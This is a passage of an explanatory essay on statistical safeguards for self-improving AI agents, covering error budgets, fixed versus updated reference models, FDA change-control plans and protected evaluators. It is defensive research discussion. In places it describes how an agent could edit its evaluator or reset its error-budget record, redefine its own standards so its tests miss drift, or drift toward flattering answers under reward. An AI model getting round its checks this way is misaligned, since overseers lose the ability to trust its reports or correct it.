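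The stricter rule, which compared each proposal with every approved version, slowed progress when every proposal was a large improvement. Sensitivity averaged 0.753 over the whole period, against 0.771 when proposals were compared only with the last version, although both rules ended at about 0.80. The stricter rule failed more seriously when conditions kept changing which version was better. It ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, while keeping the first version would have given 0.773. Bad updates had looked good when they were tested. Old versions are useful for comparison only if their results still help predict performance on future cases.

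One of the policies also keeps a separate series of benchmarks. An approved version becomes the new benchmark only if tests show that it is better than the current one, with no margin for losses. Superiority on a fixed set of measures is transitive, so a candidate needs to be compared only with the current benchmark. An agent could likewise replace its reference version only when a new version is clearly better, so that the reference improves without getting worse.

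### What US rules require

Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan for a medical device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, their likely impact, and the methods for developing, testing and introducing them. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

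In the more detailed December 2024 edition of the guidance, the FDA says that manufacturers should set in advance the criteria for accepting a change, and that a change to the plan itself will generally need a new review. A manufacturer therefore can't use the plan to loosen those criteria.

The law also restricts the choice of reference. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show them to be substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Under the U.S. Code, only the version that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared or approved before any changes under the plan may be used for that comparison. According to the FDA, a changed version can be used instead once it has been through a later review by someone other than the manufacturer.

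This rule covers only comparisons between a new device and an existing one. When a manufacturer tests updates under its own plan, the tests depend on the criteria in that plan. Devices could still get slowly worse over a series of full reviews if each review compares a device with the one cleared before it.

### A limit that no version sets

Comparing versions with each other can't guarantee that any of them is good. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, notes that some existing methods are guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the best available sequence of updates, which could be very poor. A medical program that never changes can also perform worse over time, because patients and medical practice change.

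Feng's solution is to let the program abstain. Every prediction has a loss between 0 and 1, and every abstention has a fixed cost δ, which might represent the cost of passing the case to a doctor. The system learns from incoming results how readily to approve updates and how often to abstain. If conditions change only by a limited amount at a time, its average loss never exceeds

δ + ε

With δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, for example, the limit is 0.25, no matter how bad the proposed updates or earlier versions are. But someone has to set the penalty for abstaining, and the system needs the right answers to past cases. The limit also applies to the average, so a bad month can exceed it if other months are better.

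### Fixed and updated reference models

Developers of language models face the same choice when they train a model to earn rewards for its answers. A common method gives the model a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training, and penalises it for moving away. Training then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(model, reference)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities for its answers differ from the reference's. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best possible solution, the new probability of an answer y with reward r(y) is proportional to

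reference probability of y × exp(r(y) / β)

With a fixed reference, the model stops there, however long training continues. If the developers now make the trained model the new reference and train again, the same factor applies a second time. After n rounds, the probability is proportional to

original probability of y × exp(n × r(y) / β)

So n rounds of training, with the reference updated after each, have the same effect as one round with the original reference and a penalty 1/n as strong. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a frank answer or a flattering one, and the flattering one earns β/2 more reward.

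| Rounds of training | Flattering answers with a fixed reference | Flattering answers with an updated reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 62% | 73% |
| 5 | 62% | 92% |
| 10 | 62% | 99% |

The reward is higher for the second answer. If that answer is better, the right-hand column shows steady improvement, and the fixed reference is holding the model back. If it isn't, the column shows drift. The penalty is the same in both cases because it measures only distance.

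Recent experiments have mostly shown the benefits of moving the reference. In 2025, researchers at NVIDIA trained a small reasoning model with a method called ProRL. They worried that the penalty would come to dominate a long training run and leave little room for improvement, so they periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model. The model kept improving for more than 2,000 training steps. The researchers combined these resets with several other techniques, so the result doesn't show how much the resets alone contributed. They also had a fixed outside test, because they used tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

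Another method, TR-DPO, trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other, and updates the reference during training. A separate language model, acting as judge, generally chose the answers of models trained this way over those of models trained with a fixed reference. This supports updating the reference to produce answers that the judge rates highly, but the comparison would not reveal a fault that the judge shares.

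### The prototype kilogram

A reference that never gets replaced can still change. From 1889 to 2019, a cylinder of platinum and iridium kept near Paris defined the kilogram. Its mass was exactly one kilogram by definition, even if it lost or gained material. Around 1990, scientists compared it with its copies and found that most had become heavier relative to the cylinder, by about 50 micrograms on average over a century.

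The weighings could not show whether the copies had gained mass or the prototype had lost it. Many copies had become heavier relative to the prototype, which made a change in the prototype plausible, but the copies were made of the same alloy and could have been gaining mass for a common reason. If all the cylinders had lost the same amount, the weighings would have shown no change.

A set of old checkers can give an agent the same kind of evidence. If the incumbent disagrees with nine earlier versions that agree among themselves, its standard has probably moved away from theirs. This doesn't show which standard is better, and the nine may agree only because they inherited the same fault. Versions with different origins would be better evidence, just as copies made of a different metal would have helped identify the cause of the drift.

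The kilogram also shows the value of a reference that people seldom use. In 2014, scientists found that the working standards used for everyday calibrations had drifted by about 35 micrograms from the prototype. The prototype's official copies, which were mostly kept in storage, had changed by only about one microgram on average since the previous comparison. An agent could likewise make its routine checks against a recent version and occasionally check that version against one it has kept out of use.

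In 2019 scientists replaced the cylinder that defined the kilogram with a definition based on the Planck constant, a fixed quantity in physics that can't wear away. They first measured the constant as precisely as they could in terms of the old kilogram, then chose its official value so that the new kilogram would match the old one. The new standard no longer depends on the cylinder, but its initial value came from it. An outside test for an agent also starts from an earlier standard, because someone has to choose what the test measures, using a standard they already have.

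Stored software doesn't wear out, so an old checker will give the same answer to the same input as long as it runs on equivalent hardware. But the inputs can change, and a checker that learned to recognise fraud in paper records may judge electronic ones poorly.

### An old checker with a veto

Besides measuring itself against earlier versions, an agent could keep its original checker and require that checker's approval for every upgrade. The standard would then stay fixed as the agent changed. For instance, the original Gandhi could still refuse the sixth pill.

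The first difficulty is that the old checker may not understand what it has to judge. It can test the hundredth version on problems it knows how to mark, but it may be unable to follow the reasons for that version's other decisions. If it rejects every change it doesn't understand, upgrading stops at the limit of its understanding, but if it approves such changes, a bad upgrade can pass because it is too complicated for the checker to follow.

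The old checker also blocks corrections to its own mistakes. Suppose it answers 200 yes-or-no questions and gets 160 right. One candidate keeps all of those right answers and corrects 30 of the 40 mistakes. Another keeps all 40 mistakes and adds ten new ones.

| Candidate | Right answers out of 200 | Disagreements with the old checker |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects 30 mistakes | 190 | 30 |
| Adds 10 mistakes | 150 | 10 |

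If the old checker vetoes any candidate that disagrees with it more than 20 times, it rejects the better candidate and accepts the worse one. Changing the limit would make it either reject both or accept both.

The disagreements are still useful if the agent treats them as a reason to investigate. It needs outside evidence on only 30 questions to find that the first candidate was right every time, and on only ten to find that the second was always wrong. The questions on which old and new agree can't show which is better. But the investigation will miss the ten mistakes that the first candidate shares with the old checker, and it depends on outside evidence, which may not exist when the dispute is about values.

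A veto does less harm if it is limited to matters the old checker understands and has a good record on, such as whether a plan breaks a simple prohibition. Arpit Bhayani, a software engineer, gives similar advice for agents that edit their own instructions. He recommends keeping the goal and constraints in a part the agent can't edit, letting it revise examples and phrasing, and comparing every edit with both the original specification and the previous version.

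An agent's interpretation of a fixed specification can still change. Suppose the specification tells the agent to avoid serious harm, and a series of upgrades changes what the agent counts as serious. The agent's behaviour may then move away from what the specification originally meant, even though the wording is the same. If the agent has kept the original checker, having it apply the same wording to the same cases could reveal the change.

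### Whether a self-editing system has a standard of sameness

An agent that can edit every part of itself might also edit whatever it uses to decide whether it is still the same agent. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that no standard of sameness applies unconditionally to such a system. Whether it counts as the same system depends on which part an observer chooses to treat as fixed, and the next modification may change that part too.

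Perrier puts the argument in terms of operators, which are mathematical operations on the system's possible states. U is the update, D draws the distinctions by which the system tells its own features apart, and R produces its description of itself from those distinctions. A further operator, Π, represents a criterion of identity by picking out what has to be preserved. The expression

[U, Π] = UΠ − ΠU

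is zero if it makes no difference whether the criterion is applied before or after the update. The system has an unconditional identity if some non-trivial Π satisfies

[U, Π] = [D, Π] = [R, Π] = 0

In weak self-modification, such a criterion exists, and the update changes only things outside it. In strong self-modification, the update disturbs all the basic distinctions that make up D. Perrier proves that the disturbance then spreads to the self-description, except in special cases where its effects cancel out.

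Suppose an agent calls itself cautious because it rejects any plan with more than a 5% risk of failure. An update raises the limit to 10% and changes the agent's test for caution to match. In a self-description written before the update and kept, "cautious" refers to the 5% limit, but in one written afterwards it refers to the 10% limit. The updated agent can report that it is as cautious as ever, and none of the tests it still uses will detect the change.

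The formal definition of strong self-modification doesn't by itself rule out a lasting standard. Suppose an agent has two cautious ways of judging plans and two bold ones, and an update swaps the two cautious ones and swaps the two bold ones. The update disturbs all four, but it preserves the broader distinction between cautious and bold, which could serve as a criterion of identity.

The conclusion is stronger for an agent that can make any edit, because for every criterion there is an edit that would break it. Even so, the agent may never make that edit. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents, for example, reject any change that would be worse by their current goals.

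Perrier observes that ordinary software gets its identity from outside, through source control, deployment systems and institutional records. Existing self-improving systems also keep some parts fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, kept the same language model and procedure for selecting versions, so its designers could still compare the last version with the first.

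## Limiting wrong approvals over the whole chain

A fixed test lets an agent score every version of itself on the same scale. But the agent still has to judge each upgrade from a limited number of trials, and a long chain gives it many chances to mistake luck for improvement. An error budget limits the chance of ever making that mistake. The agent decides at the start how much risk to accept over the whole chain, then divides that risk among the steps.

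Most self-improving AI systems have no such limit. They follow a greedy rule, which keeps any change that raises the score on a small set of test cases. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one set of data and believes every positive result. In one experiment, small language models revised their own instructions when there was no real improvement to find. Under the greedy rule, they adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and a larger separate test showed that 72–100% of these were not improvements. The worst-affected model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

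### Dividing the risk

Suppose an agent uses a stricter test, which a useless change has only a 5% chance of passing. If it tests 40 useless changes and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

An error budget instead starts with δ, the largest acceptable chance of any wrong approval over the whole chain. Each test k then gets an allowance α_k, the largest chance that it will pass a change that is not an improvement. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent. So if the allowances add up to no more than δ, the chance of any wrong approval is at most δ.

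An agent that knows it will run 40 tests can give each one δ/40. If it doesn't know how long the chain will be, it can use

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), most terms cancel when the allowances are summed. The first n allowances add up to δ × (1 − 1/(n + 1)), which approaches δ as n grows but never reaches it.

The agent also needs a test that stays within its allowance. ZayxShawn uses one that works like a series of bets. The incumbent and the candidate try the same cases, and the agent ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. The agent starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets half of what it has on the candidate in each remaining case. Its money grows by half when only the candidate is right, and halves when only the incumbent is right. If the candidate is no better, the money doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance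 that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The agent therefore approves the candidate once it has 1/α. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid because the agent can check the result after every case and stop at any point. Doing that with an ordinary test would raise the error rate.

The table uses δ = 0.05. Its last column gives the number of wins, with no losses, that would be enough for approval.

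| Test | Allowance | Total allowed so far | Wins in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0455 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 0.0495 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000005 | 0.04995 | 42 |

The allowance shrinks by a factor of about 500,000 over the first 1,000 tests, but the evidence needed from a clearly better candidate only about quadruples. Candidates that are only slightly better are much less likely to pass. If the test bets half its current money on each decided case, the agent will usually reject a candidate that wins fewer than about 63% of those cases. Smaller bets can detect smaller advantages, but they take longer.

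ZayxShawn limits the chance of error to 0.05 for each decision, but not for the whole run. When the experiment included one large real improvement among many useless changes, 30–42% of the changes adopted under the greedy rule were not improvements, while the betting test approved only the real one. ZayxShawn argues against dividing an error budget among the tests because each test's share soon becomes too small for real gains to pass.

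### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues accept that drawback. Their Statistical Gödel Machine replaces the original Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test and sets one error budget for the whole chain. Before each test, the system fixes the candidate upgrade, the scoring rule and the share of the error budget the test may use. It counts every test it starts, including those that fail or get interrupted, and a restart must not reset the count. If the candidate passes, the system installs exactly the version it tested.

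Let H_k mean that candidate k is no better than the incumbent, and A_k that the system approves it. The theorem assumes that the allowances never add up to more than δ and that, whenever H_k is true,

P(A_k | everything known before test k) ≤ α_k

It follows that

P(H_k and A_k both hold for at least one k) ≤ δ

The agent may use all earlier results to choose each candidate. The tests don't have to be independent, but each test's chance of a wrong approval, given what came before, must stay within its allowance.

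A corollary is that if the objective stays the same throughout and the system changes only through approved upgrades, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every approved upgrade is a real improvement by that objective, so the incumbent's score never falls. This comes close to what premise 4 requires, over a chain of any length. But the corollary doesn't guarantee any progress, since an agent that rejects every upgrade satisfies it. It also doesn't limit how much harm a wrong approval would do.

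Wu and colleagues tested the design on a program that estimates the areas under 36 curves by dividing each curve into intervals. The only thing the program could change was the number of intervals, and its score was the share of curves for which its answer came within a permitted error. They simulated 2,000 chains of 40 rounds. In each round, the program first screened a proposed number of intervals on eight randomly drawn curves. One policy adopted any proposal that did better than the incumbent on these eight. Two others went on to compare the two versions on up to 1,024 more draws. The results with a permitted error of 0.001 were:

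| Policy | Chains with any non-improving change | Final share of curves solved | Paired observations per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a test with a fixed allowance of 0.05 | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test under an error budget of 0.05 | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject every proposal | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The second test clearly prevented mistakes, but it used about nine times the resources of screening alone. Dividing a budget among the tests was not visibly better than using the fixed allowance. Screening alone also ended only about two points behind, probably because later proposals could undo earlier mistakes. With a permitted error of 0.0001, none of the policies adopted a change that failed to improve the system. The three that accepted proposals all ended at 61.0%, so the extra testing did not improve the final result.

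The budget did reduce errors in a second set of simulations, which used invented gains and losses. Between 0.15% and 0.20% of chains contained a wrong approval under the budget, compared with 3.35–3.95% under the fixed allowance. Nearly all of the wrong approvals it prevented were for changes that had no effect, and it also blocked real improvements. When the largest available gain was 0.10, the budgeted system approved about 0.3 improvements per chain, compared with 1.3 under the fixed allowance.

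Wu and colleagues also tried a very short chain on a real learning system, an image classifier. They compared the first candidate with the incumbent on 25,000 randomly drawn images. Only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the incumbent on 954, so the system adopted the candidate. The second candidate had looked 0.4 percentage points better during development, but only it was right on 401 draws and only the incumbent on 405, so the system kept the incumbent. On a separate set of images, the second candidate was only 0.04 points better.

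### Why approvals dry up

A budgeted agent becomes less and less likely to approve small improvements as its allowance for each test shrinks. Wu and colleagues calculated how often their test would approve a candidate with a real gain of 0.10, using at most 512 observations. It would do so 29% of the time with an allowance of 0.05, but only 4.6% of the time with the smaller allowance for the tenth test. Even the best possible test would approve the candidate only 14.6% of the time with that smaller allowance.

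They also prove that if every test uses at most a fixed number of new yes-or-no observations, the agent will almost certainly make only finitely many upgrades, however long it goes on proposing them. Feng and colleagues had noticed the same loss of approving power in their work on medical software. An agent may be able to escape this limit by collecting more evidence for later tests. It can't start a new budget, because then the original δ would no longer cover the whole chain.

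A chain can also stall because the agent stops proposing improvements. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) studies what limits performance in such systems. A harness is the software around a language model, including its instructions, tools and memory. An agent that has run out of ideas needs a better way to generate them, but if its good ideas keep failing the test, it needs more or better evidence.

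### Limiting the share of bad upgrades

An agent can keep more of its good ideas if it tolerates a few wrong approvals. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the expected share of approved updates that are unacceptable, instead of the chance of approving any unacceptable update at all. They call this share the false evolution rate and their method TRUST.

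An update is unacceptable if it lowers the agent's score, which runs from 0 to 1, by at least the tolerance ε. TRUST guarantees that the expected value of F/R over the whole chain is at most a chosen limit q, where F is the number of unacceptable updates approved and R is the number of all updates approved. If the agent approves nothing, F/R counts as zero.

This makes the budget less strict as the chain goes on, because one bad update is all of the agent's approvals if it comes first but only a tenth of them if it comes after nine others. If q is 0.30 and the agent spreads its budget evenly over 30 rounds, the first test has an allowance of 0.01, and a test that comes after nine approvals has 0.10, unless that exceeds a preset maximum. TRUST also uses a language model to rate how promising each candidate looks and adjusts the allowance accordingly. The guarantee holds even if those ratings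 are poor, because TRUST fixes the allowance before the test and never exceeds the budget.

Gao and colleagues tried TRUST on three sets of tasks, with two language models and 30 rounds per run. They set q at 0.30 and ε at 0.10, but reported a stricter measure, counting every approved update that brought no improvement. On average, 45.59% of the updates approved under the greedy rule brought no improvement, compared with 2.78% under TRUST. The largest fall in score during a run averaged about five percentage points under the greedy rule and 0.05 under TRUST.

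The final scores were much closer. TRUST gained an average of 24.8 points over the starting version, compared with 23.6 for the greedy rule, which did better in two of the six combinations of task and model. A greedy agent can make many mistakes and still do well if its good updates are large enough. The mistakes matter more when a temporary loss does lasting harm, or when real improvements are rare.

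The comparison included two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine. One approved nothing, and the other approved three updates in 30 runs. The simplest test that Wu and colleagues describe helps explain why there were so few approvals. With 200 observations and an error allowance of 0.025, it approves a candidate only if the measured gain is above 0.19, which few single updates achieve.

### What the tolerance lets through

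TRUST's guarantee doesn't cover losses smaller than ε. With ε = 0.10, an agent could approve ten updates in a row that each lowered its score by 0.09, taking it from 0.95 to 0.05 while its false evolution rate stayed at zero. Few such updates would pass a test with only 200 cases, because the agent needs clear evidence that the loss is below 0.10. With plenty of fresh test data, almost all of them could pass, since more data makes it easier to show that a loss is below ε without making ε smaller.

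Gao and colleagues account for this in a separate result on the agent's total gain, which subtracts a loss of up to ε for each approved update. The limit of q = 0.30 also allows up to 30% of approved updates, on average, to be worse than the tolerance permits. The experimental results were far better than the guarantee required, and Gao and colleagues say their theory only partly explains why.

### Using the same test cases again

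Few agents have a new set of test cases for every upgrade. If an agent studies its mistakes on old cases when it designs the next candidate, the candidate may improve on those cases but not on others.

TRUST corrects for this by holding a candidate to a stricter standard when its test cases have been used before. In each round, it draws cases at random from a fixed pool, calculates the chance that the next one appeared in an earlier round, and tightens the standard as that chance rises. With the settings Gao and colleagues used, a candidate has to show that it loses less than 0.10 if every case is new, and less than 0.08 if every case is old.

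The correction is sufficient only if reuse inflates a bad candidate's score by no more than this difference of 0.02. Gao and colleagues assume this is true, and they have no method for measuring how large the correction should be. They tested different sizes on one model and set of tasks. Without the correction, 23.33% of approved updates were not improvements. The standard correction reduced this to 10%, and one three times as large reduced it to zero, but the agent then gained less overall.

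Wu and colleagues avoid the assumption by limiting their claim to accuracy on a fixed pool of cases. They draw test cases at random from the pool after the candidate is final, so the test gives valid evidence of that accuracy even if some cases have come up before. A candidate that had memorised the answers to the whole pool would correctly pass, because it would be better on the pool, though it might be worse on everything else.

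### Edits that change the conditions of their own test

An upgrade can also change the situations an agent meets. Suppose an upgraded assistant asks its users more questions. The users will give it different information, and some will bring it different problems. A test on the old problems may then poorly predict how well the new version will do.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, describes a system called SEA that allows for this. Like the Statistical Gödel Machine, it draws on a fixed error budget. It runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the gain. It then subtracts a penalty for the shift that the edit may cause, and approves the edit if

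lower bound on the gain − s × W ≥ −ε

W measures how far apart the two versions' scores are as a whole, and s is a setting for how strongly a change in the agent alters its own conditions. For example, if the lower bound is 0.03 and W is 0.10, the left-hand side is 0.01 when s = 0.2 and −0.02 when s = 0.5. The penalty rises with any difference in scores, so a large improvement also brings a large penalty.

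Sengupta acknowledges that nobody has proved that the limit on wrong approvals holds when the agent proposes its own edits and those edits alter later tasks. The separate statistical methods in SEA have proofs, but most of the proofs assume that the tasks and the evaluator don't depend on the agent. The correction also works only if s is large enough, and Sengupta sets s by hand because there is no way to get a guaranteed estimate of it during a run.

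In Sengupta's experiments, an agent solved 29 of 52 software repair tasks with all of SEA's self-improvement methods turned off, and 36 with only this approval test turned on. According to the logs, the test approved no edits, so the seven-task difference came from chance. Under a greedy rule, that difference would have counted in favour of whatever change the agent had just made.

### The price of small steps

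The smaller an improvement is, the more evidence an agent needs to confirm it. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a simple test in which each paired observation is the difference between the two versions' scores on one case. If the candidate's real average gain is μ, the test will approve it with probability at least 1 − β when the number of observations n satisfies

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

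Here α is the test's error allowance, β is the chance of missing a real gain, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose an agent wants to gain 0.2 in total, with an error budget of 0.05 and a 10% chance of missing the gain at each test. It can make the whole change in one step, or divide both the gain and the budget equally among several steps.

| Number of steps | Gain per step | Allowance per step | Observations per step | Observations in total |
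|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 530 | 530 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 2,400 | 4,700 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 17,000 | 84,000 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 73,000 | 730,000 |

Dividing the gain by ten multiplies the observations needed for each step by 100. With ten steps, the total rises by a factor of 1,000, and the smaller allowance for wrong approvals at each step adds almost 40% more. Even with that many observations, the agent has only about a 35% chance of approving all ten steps if each check independently has a 10% chance of missing a real gain. Raising that chance to about 90% would take almost a million observations.

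These numbers are sufficient for one particular test, but another test can need fewer observations. The formula has to cover versions whose scores differ a great deal from case to case, whereas small upgrades often leave most answers unchanged. The exact test that Wu and colleagues used for their image classifier counts only the cases on which the two versions differ. If each of the ten steps corrects the agent's answer on 2% of cases and never makes a right answer wrong, this test would need about 590 observations per step, or 5,900 in all. It would need about 40 to confirm the whole gain of 0.2 in one step, so small steps still need roughly 150 times as many observations.

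An error budget therefore gives an agent a reason to take large steps, which conflicts with the case for small ones in premise 1. One compromise is to make ten small changes on a copy, check each for obvious faults, and then test their combined gain against the incumbent. The combined test needs only 530 observations by the formula. But a harmful change can go unnoticed among nine good ones, and the agent would be approving a version that differs from the incumbent in ten ways.

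### A checker the agent cannot edit

All of these methods depend on what Wu and colleagues call the protected verification layer, which the agent cannot change. It includes the evaluator, access to the test data, the code for the statistical test and the record of the remaining budget. An agent that could edit that record could set the count back to one and give itself a new budget. If it could edit the evaluator, it could make any candidate look better. Wu and colleagues say that a change to this layer needs a separate justification, because an approval under the old rules doesn't cover a change to the rules.

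Designers of other self-improving systems set similar limits. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends keeping evaluators, audit logs and permissions strictly outside the software that the agent can alter. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) adds that an agent shouldn't gain new authority just because it has created a new ability, and calls for continual checks for drift in the evaluator. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a system that may edit its local evaluator only when the results differ from those of a second evaluator in the real world. This comparison allows the agent to improve the local evaluator.

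A protected checker avoids the circularity of an agent judging changes to its own judgement, but doesn't solve it. For example, the agent that switched from trusting written records to trusting witnesses found that its new method won all 30 disputed cases, because it used that method to settle them. The error budget doesn't prevent this mistake, because it limits only errors due to chance. A useless change would have about a one in a billion chance of winning all 30 cases by luck, so with a budget of 0.05 the new method would pass even if this were the agent's seven-thousandth test.

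The boundary can still leave the agent a lot of freedom. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a fixed procedure determined what the agent should improve. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does a task and another that proposes changes, and it can rewrite either part. The underlying language model stays the same.

One group of hyperagents learned to predict which research papers a conference would accept and to design rewards for training simulated robots. On new papers, the typical score rose from 0 to 0.71, partly because the agents learned to answer in the required format, which the first version had failed to do. When Zhang and colleagues kept the part that proposes changes fixed, the typical score stayed at 0. They then moved the improved agents to a new task, grading solutions to mathematics problems. Using only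 the part that proposes changes gave a gain of 0.62, compared with 0.63 for the complete agents. So the hyperagents had become better at improving agents as well as at their original tasks.

Some of the agents had also written code to record their scores over time and notes on what had worked. In one note, an agent observed that its latest version was accepting 94% of papers and had become less accurate. It blamed an overcorrection in the previous version and planned a repair. The agent could notice the fault because the scores came from outside the program it was editing.

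Hyperagents have no error budget, and nothing limits the chance that a new version will be worse. Zhang and colleagues instead keep every working version in an archive and favour those with high scores when choosing which to develop further, so a bad version doesn't have to replace a good one. When they removed the archive, so that each new version replaced the last, the typical score on papers again stayed at 0.

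In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues did not let the hyperagents edit the tests or the rule for choosing which versions to develop, partly for safety and partly to make the experiments more stable. They have since made preliminary attempts to let the agents change the selection rule, and they suggest letting future agents adapt the evaluation process too. An agent with that freedom would no longer have the fixed objective that Wu and colleagues' corollary requires.
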